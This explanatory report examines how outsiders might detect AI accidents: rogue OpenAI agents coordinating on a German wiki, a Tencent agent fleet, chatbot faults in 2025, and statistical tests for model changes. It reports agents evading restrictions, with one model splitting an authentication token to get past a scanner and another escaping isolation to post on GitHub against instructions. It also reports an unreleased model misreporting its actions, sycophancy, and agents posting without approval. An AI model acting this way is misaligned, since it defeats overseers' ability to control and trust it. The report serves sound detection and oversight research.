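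A wrong guess about whether someone ordered an attack could be dangerous. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Schneier also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. Officials who had only the target's logs would have to decide how to respond before they knew whether anyone had ordered the attack.

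Developers could shorten that period by giving possible victims details to check against their own records, such as the accounts and addresses the agents used. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what to share. Only 12 percent of the disclosures in Manifold Security's list gave the exact model and version. In *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, Townsend (2026) reported on 20 October that three American agencies had published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, including how to detect and report them.

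## Can outsiders find stray AI agents by searching the public internet?

Outsiders have found several groups of stray agents by searching for traces the agents left on public web pages. In the best-known search, in August 2026, outsiders found thousands of messages on a German wiki, about two months after the agents had mostly stopped posting there. Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered its intruder in private logs.

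### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German-language site about programming that any visitor can edit, though by 2026 hardly anybody did. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the main dates. On 11 May, agents left test posts on another old wiki. On 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, and on 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, roughly one every 47 seconds. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

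The agents were answering research questions under a time limit and left each other answers and advice. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability. That seems mistaken, because the questions that outsiders have recovered are about subjects such as construction wages and cancer rates.

Published counts of the messages differ. Ars Technica reports the researchers' count of 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names over six weeks. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter, reports more than 15,000 edits. Both could be right, because a single edit can add several messages to a page.

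The moderator had seen some of the evidence nine days after the first post. But a wiki that anyone can edit attracts spam, which often looks like a list of links, and it is unclear whether the moderator ever realized that AI agents were responsible. The cleanup continued through June, and the agents responded by backing up their pages. If the moderator had deleted everything quickly and the site had kept no record of it, the researchers might have found nothing in August.

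### How the researchers found them

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, worked with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen to look for traces that other agents might have left on the internet. They tried several methods and had no tip about DseWiki.

The method that worked began with a guess that a developer might let its agents read web pages but stop them from posting anything. On some old websites, a visitor can change a page just by opening the right link, so an agent that was only supposed to read could still leave a message there. According to an appendix to the researchers' report, which Willison quotes, they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software work like this. Its list included early wikis. They then used a script to look into each category. When they asked Kimi for well-known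 examples, the second wiki program it listed was UseModWiki, which DseWiki appears to run on.

Once the researchers were looking at the right site, they easily recognized the agents. The users called themselves agents, posted faster than people could, and were preoccupied with the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests.

The researchers found the messages in late August and published their report on 4 September, 103 days after the first message. For most of that time, the messages met nearly all the conditions for detection. They were on a public site and in plain language, and many had "OpenAI" in the author's name. The sensor condition failed because nobody who would have understood the messages was reading them.

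### Searching for matching traces

The researchers also published their data, and within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had used it to find more sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the unusual names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who share their finds online.

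Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Satter and Seetharaman, in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describe three kinds of match with DseWiki:

- Data: the same string of characters appeared on another site at around the same time.
- Names: the users had identical or similar names.
- Questions: the posts dealt with the same obscure subject, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

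A long string of characters is very unlikely to appear on two unrelated sites by chance, so an exact match is strong evidence that the same group of agents used both. A similar name is weaker evidence, because unrelated users can choose similar names. A matching question is stronger evidence when it is unrelated to the site's subject. For example, people might well discuss cancer in Iowa on a health forum, but probably not on a wiki about puzzles.

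These searches found traces of agents on some unlikely websites. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents had made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on simple text-sharing sites. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces in a public page of visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested one news address there tens of thousands of times, and the page had logged the queries they attached to the address.

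The investigators agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites, but their own totals varied.

| Who searched | Further sites found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff | At least 10 | Satter and Seetharaman |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Axios |
| CivAI, a California nonprofit | 18 | Satter and Seetharaman |
| Von Arx's group | 23 | Satter and Seetharaman |

The totals probably vary partly because the groups differed in what they were willing to count. Most of Swarmchasers' finds were a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. Investigators could also define a site differently. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, which could count as one site or six. The totals were also changing quickly. Von Arx told Reuters of 23 sites, while Axios reported that her group's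 updated report listed ten.

The overlap between two groups' lists of sites could give a rough idea of how many sites both groups had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

- Estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B ÷ sites on both lists

Nobody seems to have published how many of CivAI's 18 sites were also among Von Arx's 23. If 12 were, the estimated total would be 18 × 23 ÷ 12, or about 35 sites, and the two groups would have found 29 of them between them. Even with the real overlap, the estimate would probably be too low, because the formula assumes that the searches were independent and many investigators started from the same DseWiki data. They could all have missed a site where the agents used different names and worked on different questions.

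### Who was running the agents?

About half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is a reason to investigate OpenAI, but it is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can choose such a name. According to the researchers, public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other customers.

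The logs also recorded visits by people connected with OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after such visits, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. The test could also have ended as planned at about that time. Seetharaman and Satter say only that the visits came after the episode. Whatever the exact order, OpenAI's staff had no obvious reason to keep visiting a neglected German wiki before anyone had written about it, unless they already knew what had happened there. The visits are therefore better evidence than the names or the use of Azure.

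Reuters also had evidence from inside the company. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept it quiet. OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen, and later acknowledged the "wiki incident" without saying when it had learned of it. By 7 September the European Commission had confirmed receiving a report on the incident from OpenAI, but it would not say when the report arrived. A regulator may therefore have known before the public did. Leitner told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

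Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague in Congress wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

OpenAI has acknowledged DseWiki but none of the other wikis and text-sharing sites, according to Axios. The case for linking those sites to OpenAI depends on how closely their traces match DseWiki's. If a site has the same long strings from the same weeks, the same agents probably left them. A few posts in a similar style could have come from another company's agents or from a person. For most of the sites that Swarmchasers found, volunteers can read the posts but cannot tell who was running the agents.

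Publication also made the traces easy to fake. Since 4 September, anyone has been able to copy the agents' names and phrases onto an old wiki, as a joke or to embarrass OpenAI. A post that a site's own server dated to May is much harder for an outsider to forge, so a matching post from after publication is weaker evidence than one from before. Investigators could withhold a few details and use them to test later finds, though that would make it harder for volunteers to help.

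### A fleet on Tencent's cloud

Swarmchasers' next major find took days instead of months because its members were already watching urlquery.net, a free security service that agents used. The service opens any link a visitor submits and publishes a report on what happened. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) notes that monitoring urlquery.net had already revealed months of activity by OpenAI's agents.

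On 28 September, a new group of agents began using urlquery.net to look up places on Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. A typical task was to find out which gate most visitors to Chengdu's zoo used. Swarmchasers published a first account six days later, on 4 October, while the agents were still active. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), Swarmchasers' full report, covers the activity up to 8 October. By then the agents had made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, most of which failed.

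The investigators could also see where the agents sent their results. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* reports that all 17 message inboxes they inspected led back to servers in Hong Kong belonging to Tencent, one of Alibaba's main rivals. Tencent rents out its servers, so this did not prove that the company was running the agents. A machine called "hysandbox-ats" that relayed the agents' traffic was a more specific clue, since Tencent uses "HY" for its Hunyuan models.

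Tencent's Hunyuan unit then confirmed the agents were part of its work. According to TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, the unit said it had been evaluating other companies' models and had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. If that is correct, the server name correctly identified the operator but would have misled anyone who used it to identify the model.

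The agents probably misidentified themselves. Of 1,810 scan reports from the fleet's busiest period, 211 carried the label "claude", the name of Anthropic's models. The investigators compared the agents' code with that of several models and found it closer to Hunyuan and to GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. They also asked Hy3, one of Tencent's models, what it was, and it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 attempts. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the investigators thought the most plausible explanation was that Tencent had given the agents instructions written for Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code". An investigator who relied on the label would have accused the wrong company. The names on DseWiki did point to the right company, but confirming that required the other evidence.

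The investigators communicated with the fleet while it was still running. They had noticed an agent using the word "fleet", which they had coined, and concluded that agents were reading their report. They added text to it, hidden from human readers, that invited agents to ask for help through an inbox. The first messages arrived on 7 October. One agent said it was Claude, and another explained its task but declined to describe its system.

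The hidden text gave outsiders a new way to question stray agents, but it also affected the evidence. It contained false claims, for example that the service had already helped other agents. Once agents have read such a text, their behavior may partly be a response to the investigators. The scan reports from before 4 October do not have this problem, because the investigators had not yet published anything for the agents to read.

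### What a public search can miss

DseWiki and the Tencent fleet were unusually easy to find because the agents needed public websites to do their work. A search like Von Arx's would not find an agent that gets into a private system and leaves nothing on a public page. Even on public sites, an agent can read thousands of pages without leaving a trace visible to anyone but the site's owner.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* reports that a security company, Asymmetric Security, used only public data to find signs, within 48 hours, that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 more websites. It also reports that the agents had erased or hidden some of the records, so other evidence may no longer exist.

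Each discovery of stray agents makes similar ones easier to detect, but it may help little with unfamiliar ones. Willison suggests that OpenAI's agents may have learned which wiki to use during training. If so, agents from the same model might return to the same sites, and a volunteer could catch them by checking a short list every day. Another developer's agents, with different tasks and restrictions, might never visit those sites. Watching urlquery.net exposed both OpenAI's and Tencent's agents because both needed a way around limits on their web access. Agents with unrestricted access would not have that need and could misbehave without ever using the service.

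Finding few signs of agents on urlquery.net in a given week would therefore be little evidence about agents that don't use the site. Von Arx was also cautious about her own group's count, telling Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there."

### Incident databases

Instead of searching the internet, outsiders could consult a database of AI incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that draws on news stories and uses AI to write the summaries. It could not have given early warning of the DseWiki case, because its first entries on the case are from 4 September, the day Reuters published the story.

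The entries also get facts wrong. The agents began posting in May 2026, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the episode to the spring of 2024, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Reuters had written "this spring" and "in May" without naming the year, so the software may have guessed it.

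Two days later, a third entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), made a different mistake by attributing both the activity on the wiki and the attack on Hugging Face to the same escaped agents. Nolan reports that researchers believe two separate groups were involved, and that the agents on the wiki had permission to use the web.

These errors would matter to anyone who used the database to study trends. A simple count would show three incidents instead of one, spread over three years, and would suggest that OpenAI's agents had been taking over websites since 2023. Even with the correct dates, the count would depend partly on how much people searched. Several groups of volunteers began searching in September 2026, so reported cases could rise that autumn even if agents were straying no more often than before. If the volunteers lost interest,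 reports could fall even though agents were still straying.

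## Would a model's behavior in public use give an accident away?

Outsiders can observe a fault in a released model because customers receive its faulty answers. Four episodes from 2025 show that customers can notice odd behavior quickly. But each time the public had to wait for the company to explain the cause, in one case for six weeks.

### Faults that users noticed

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. It praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that by Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's "early assessment", published on 2 May, was that several training changes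 had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. One change rewarded the kind of answer that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. A single user might well enjoy a flattering answer, so the fault may have become obvious only when many people compared their answers.

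Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, had a more conspicuous fault. On 14 May 2025 it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each question. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

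SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had told it to address the topic. That was close to the official explanation, but a chatbot's account of itself is poor evidence. Tencent's Hy3, for example, usually called itself Claude when investigators asked what it was.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed one of Grok's instructions the same day (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). In its first statement, xAI credited X's users with helping it identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that chatbots learn from unfiltered online data and that earlier changes to Grok appeared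 to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

Late on 11 July, xAI explained more specifically that an update with obsolete code had made Grok susceptible to other users' posts, including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* includes the company's statement that the update was active for 16 hours and was unrelated to the underlying language model. Hall's interpretation was reasonable, but nobody could have found the obsolete code by reading Grok's posts.

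A less obvious fault began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. The error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Two more bugs followed late in the month, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Then a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic caused more requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

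Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that Anthropic had identified the causes, and the full account followed five days later. The company's own tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

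| Fault in 2025 | Began | Company explained the cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April | 2 May | 8 days |
| Grok on South Africa | 14 May | 15 May | Less than 2 days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | By 8 July | 11 July | About 3 days |
| Degraded Claude answers | 5 August | 17 September | 43 days |

Differences in how much the faulty behavior stood out from normal behavior help explain these delays. A working chatbot would almost never answer a baseball question with a remark about genocide, so a single screenshot was very strong evidence of a fault. A mediocre answer from Claude was almost no evidence, because a working model also gives some. A rise in complaints was better evidence, but outsiders did not know how many complaints Anthropic normally received.

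Outsiders also could not tell from Grok's posts whether a fault was an accident. If xAI's explanations are correct, someone deliberately tampered with the prompt in May, while the company itself released a bad update in July. Both times, users saw a chatbot that suddenly seemed obsessed with an offensive subject.

### Testing whether a model has changed

Outsiders can also test a model instead of waiting for complaints. One unusual answer proves little, because a language model's answers to the same question can vary by chance. A tester therefore sends each prompt repeatedly on two dates and compares the two sets of answers.

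Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. In their main experiments, they asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and collected an average of ten continuations per extract from each of the two sources they were comparing. They then took pairs of continuations of the same extract and counted the positions at which both had the same token:

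- Distance = average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If the model has not changed, two answers from different sets match about as often as two from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions within each set but only 9 between the sets, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the test reports a change.

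The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for changes such as hidden watermarks or less precise weights, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Gao and her co-authors then examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Using a stricter false-alarm rate, they found that 11 of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

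Newer methods are cheaper and can detect smaller changes. Some services return each token along with the probabilities of the leading candidates for it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded these probabilities for the first token of the reply. They tried this on 290 altered copies of five small models. On average, their measure gave an altered copy a higher difference score than an unaltered one 91.5 percent of the time. The 2024 test scored 67 percent, and guessing would score 50. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the older test. But only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to AI models, return the probabilities.

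*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text of its answers. The method relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At the lowest temperature, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, and a small change to the weights leaves that token in first place. But if two tokens are almost tied, the answer varies, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The researchers found prompts with such ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They tried the method on 131 services and reported that it cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests.

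Constant monitoring produces false alarms. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about one a day even if the model never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with a statistical method that adds up the evidence from successive checks, so a tester can look at the result at any time and still control the error rate.

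All these tests need something to compare the model with. If the weights are public, testers can run their own copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test, which compares a single answer from the service with typically 100 from the tester's copy. For a closed model like Claude, testers have only the answers they recorded earlier, so a fault present since release would never show up as a change.

Passing a test doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged some of them, but the paper warns that a pass doesn't show how a service responds to prompts outside the sample.

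### Why a change does not reveal its cause

Companies routinely change their models and servers. They may retrain a model to make it safer, store its weights less precisely to save money, edit the system prompt or move to different chips. Bugs and attackers who plant hidden faults can also alter a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and used their test to find likely changes, without trying to separate these causes. At six of the providers, the average service appeared to change between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year. Because such changes are ordinary, detecting one is weak evidence of an accident.

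The 2025 faults came from a training update, a tampered prompt, obsolete code and a set of server bugs. In each case, a statistical test would at best have shown only that the answers were different.

Outsiders can sometimes narrow down the cause by comparing the same model's answers on different platforms. Amazon's and Google's cloud services also offer Claude, and Anthropic says that two of its three bugs did not affect them. If answers change on only one platform, the cause is probably not the model's weights. Outsiders can also check published system prompts for suspicious edits. xAI posted Grok's online after the May incident, though checking them helps only if the company uses the version it publishes.

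### How many conversations it takes to find a rare fault

A fault may affect so few answers that a tester never sees it. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 100,000 conversations, each random test conversation has a 99.999 percent chance of looking normal:

- Chance of missing the fault in n conversations = 0.99999ⁿ
- 0.99999ⁿ = 0.05 when n is about 300,000

A tester would therefore need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. For any rare fault, dividing 3 by its rate gives nearly the same answer. Anthropic's figures for the routing error show how much the number can vary:

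| Share of Sonnet 4 requests affected | Where and when | Random requests needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 percent | Worst hour, 31 August | 18 |
| 0.8 percent | From 5 August | About 370 |
| 0.18 percent | Amazon's service at its peak | About 1,700 |
| Less than 0.0004 percent | Google's service | More than 750,000 |

These numbers are right only if each request has the same independent chance of going wrong. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. A tester with a single account could have seen many bad answers in a row or none.

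The tester must also recognize the fault. Among 300,000 conversations, only about three would be faulty. If an automatic checker wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the others, someone would have to find those three among about 300 false alarms.

The public has far more conversations with a popular model than any tester could. If a model has 10 million conversations a day, a fault that appears in 1 of every 100,000 would affect about 100 of them. If the fault were as obvious as Grok's, one of those users would probably post a screenshot before a tester found it. But if it were a subtle security hole in a program the model wrote, all 100 users might miss it. Testers are more useful for faults that are common but hard to notice in any single answer, because they can compare many answers at once.

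### Faults that need a trigger

A larger sample does not help if none of the test conversations can set off the fault. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure programs only when a project's files contain a particular ten-letter code. Ordinary test questions would not contain the code, and a tester who tried 300,000 of the roughly 141 trillion possible ten-letter combinations at random would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of finding it.

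An attacker might choose such a trigger, but triggers also arise by accident. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that on one type of chip, Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. A tester who used only higher temperatures would not have met those conditions. One of the bugs of August 2025 appeared only when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together, and it also depended on which operations had run just before and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and an outsider could not control these conditions.

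A test for changes could still detect a hidden fault indirectly. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia extracts. If someone retrained a public model to add a hidden fault, the test might detect the retraining even without the trigger, though the change would look like any other update. The test would miss a fault in separate software that reacted to one phrase and left every other answer unchanged.

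### Models that outsiders cannot query

None of these methods works on a model that the public cannot use. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model used external tools when that was unsafe.

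OpenAI found these problems before release, so this was not an accident involving a released model, but it shows how much of a model's relevant behavior can be hidden from outsiders. They had no answers from GPT-6.1 Astra to examine and learned of its faults only because OpenAI disclosed them. OpenAI itself did not yet know what caused the decline, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate.

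Users might have found these faults hard to detect even if OpenAI had released the model. Someone who gives an agent a long task often relies on its report of what it did. If the report leaves out an unauthorized step, the user has to check the agent's logs or the affected files to discover it.

An unreleased model can also cause an accident during training. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Mint notes that the model was an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders could not have tested it either.

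OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders can now test whether the new model stays within its instructions, but they cannot measure how much it has improved because they have no answers from GPT-6.1 Astra.

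## Can weak or missing signals add up to a dependable alarm?

If an accident stays inside an AI company, outsiders may get only weak signs of it, such as a drop in power use, a late product or a resignation. Several weak signs can together be strong evidence of an accident, unless they all have the same innocent cause. Some accidents give outsiders no signs.

### Accidents with nothing to detect

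Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. Outsiders therefore knew the model existed, but not that it had been getting around its restrictions when OpenAI's staff used it. In one case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

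OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and a new monitoring system, and then restored limited access. It first described these steps on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), several weeks after staff had resumed using the model. The pause would have changed almost nothing outside the company, because it affected only a limited group of employees.

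One of the model's actions did leave a public trace. OpenAI was testing it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found an improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for posting on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After an hour, the model found a weakness in the software meant to isolate it and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly removed the entry from consideration, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

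Experts were reading the entry closely, so the sensor condition held. The contrast condition failed because the entry looked like the good contributions the contest was meant to collect. It is unclear whether any participants realized that a model had posted it against instructions.

OpenAI's post did not mention the Hugging Face break-in, although on the same day its staff found the credentials linking OpenAI's agents to it. A company that is open about one accident may have others that it has not disclosed or has only just discovered.

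Meta had a contained accident in March 2026. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that the faulty advice led an engineer to expose sensitive company and user data to employees who should not have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours.

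The data reached only Meta's own employees, so outsiders had nothing to measure. As at Sverdlovsk, the first evidence came through people. Outsiders learned of the accident about a week later because a reporter obtained internal messages and an incident report for The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. Meta then confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

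An AI model that sabotaged its developer's research could be even harder to detect. If a model helping with safety experiments planted small errors in the results, the chips would still run for as long as usual and draw the same amount of power. Outsiders might eventually notice that the company's research was progressing slowly, but research often progresses slowly without sabotage.

If engineers discovered in testing that a model was deceptive, outsiders would see much the same thing. The engineers might retrain the model and say nothing, and the public would see at most a late release. If they failed to discover the deception, it wouldn't even delay the release.

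### Combining the signs

A calculation can illustrate how much a few weak signs could add, though all its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a company has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious contained accident in any given week, or about one accident every 19 years. Suppose also that a long halt in training is 25 times as likely in a week with an accident as in a week without one.

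Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It is easiest to apply to odds, and a chance of 0.1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 999:

- Odds after a sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio
- (1 ÷ 999) × 25 = 25 ÷ 999, or odds of 25 to 999
- 25 ÷ (25 + 999) = about 2.4 percent

Given the halt, an accident is far more probable than before, but a harmless explanation is still about 40 times as likely. A second, independent sign with a likelihood ratio of 5 would multiply the odds of an accident by 5.

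| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.1 percent |
| One sign with a ratio of 25 | 25 | 2.4 percent |
| A second, independent sign with a ratio of 5 | 125 | 11 percent |
| One fallout-like sign | 10,000 | 91 percent |

In principle, enough weak signs together could be as strong evidence as the fallout. Three more independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, would raise the chance that an accident happened from 11 to 94 percent. But an observer who waits for several signs will miss any accident that produces only one or two.

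To see how many, suppose that the first sign appears in half of all accidents and in 2 percent of ordinary weeks, and that the second appears in half of all accidents and in 10 percent of ordinary weeks. These figures give the same ratios of 25 and 5. The observer can then choose when to raise an alarm:

| Alarm rule | Accidents caught | False alarms at one company | Chance that an alarm is real |
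|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 75 percent | About six a year | 0.6 percent |
| First sign | 50 percent | About one a year | 2.4 percent |
| Both signs | 25 percent | About one in ten years | 11 percent |

None of these rules would make a dependable alarm. Even with the strictest rule, someone watching 20 companies would get about two false alarms a year and miss three out of four accidents.

The starting probability matters as much as the signs. If accidents happened in 1 percent of weeks, the first sign would raise the chance to about 20 percent, and both together to 56 percent. For minor accidents at a large developer in 2026, the true rate was probably higher than 0.1 percent. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because they would have to count the accidents that nobody disclosed.

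The observer also learns a little when neither sign appears in a given week. The chance of an accident falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.03 percent, but the observer was already 99.9 percent sure that nothing had happened. This drop also applies only to accidents that tend to produce these signs, and Meta's was not of that kind.

### Signs with a shared cause

The calculation multiplied the two ratios, which is correct only if the signs are independent. Here, independence means that once an observer knows whether there was an accident, seeing one sign does not change the chance of seeing the other.

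Many of the signs discussed so far would fail that test. A long halt in training can lower a data center's power draw, whether the engineers are dealing with an accident or replacing a cable. Someone who already knows about the halt therefore learns almost nothing more from the electricity meter. The second ratio is close to 1, so the chance of an accident stays at about 2.4 percent.

Other signs overlap only partly. Suppose the second sign is a sudden burst of security work, which appears in 10 percent of ordinary weeks. When training halts for an ordinary reason, such as a planned upgrade, security staff often use the downtime to do this work, so the figure rises to 40 percent. If the security work still appears in half of all accidents, its ratio is 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. The chance of an accident given both signs would be 3 percent instead of 11 percent.

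News reports can create the same problem. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so treating both as evidence would count some of the same information twice. Meta's confirmation was much more valuable because the company had its own records of the incident.

### What an organization's behavior reveals

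Outsiders can also watch for a company pausing training, shelving a product, losing staff or suddenly improving its security. Any of these can follow an accident, but they also have ordinary causes.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both an accident and a test result as reasons for the company's slowdown in August 2026. The accident was the attack on Hugging Face. The test result was early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, which would have been a reason for caution even if nothing had gone wrong. An outsider who detected the slowdown could not have told how much each had contributed.

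The company also did a great deal of security work, most of it inside its own systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Outsiders might notice new job advertisements or contractors, but a company could also hire security staff because it feared spies or because its models had become more valuable.

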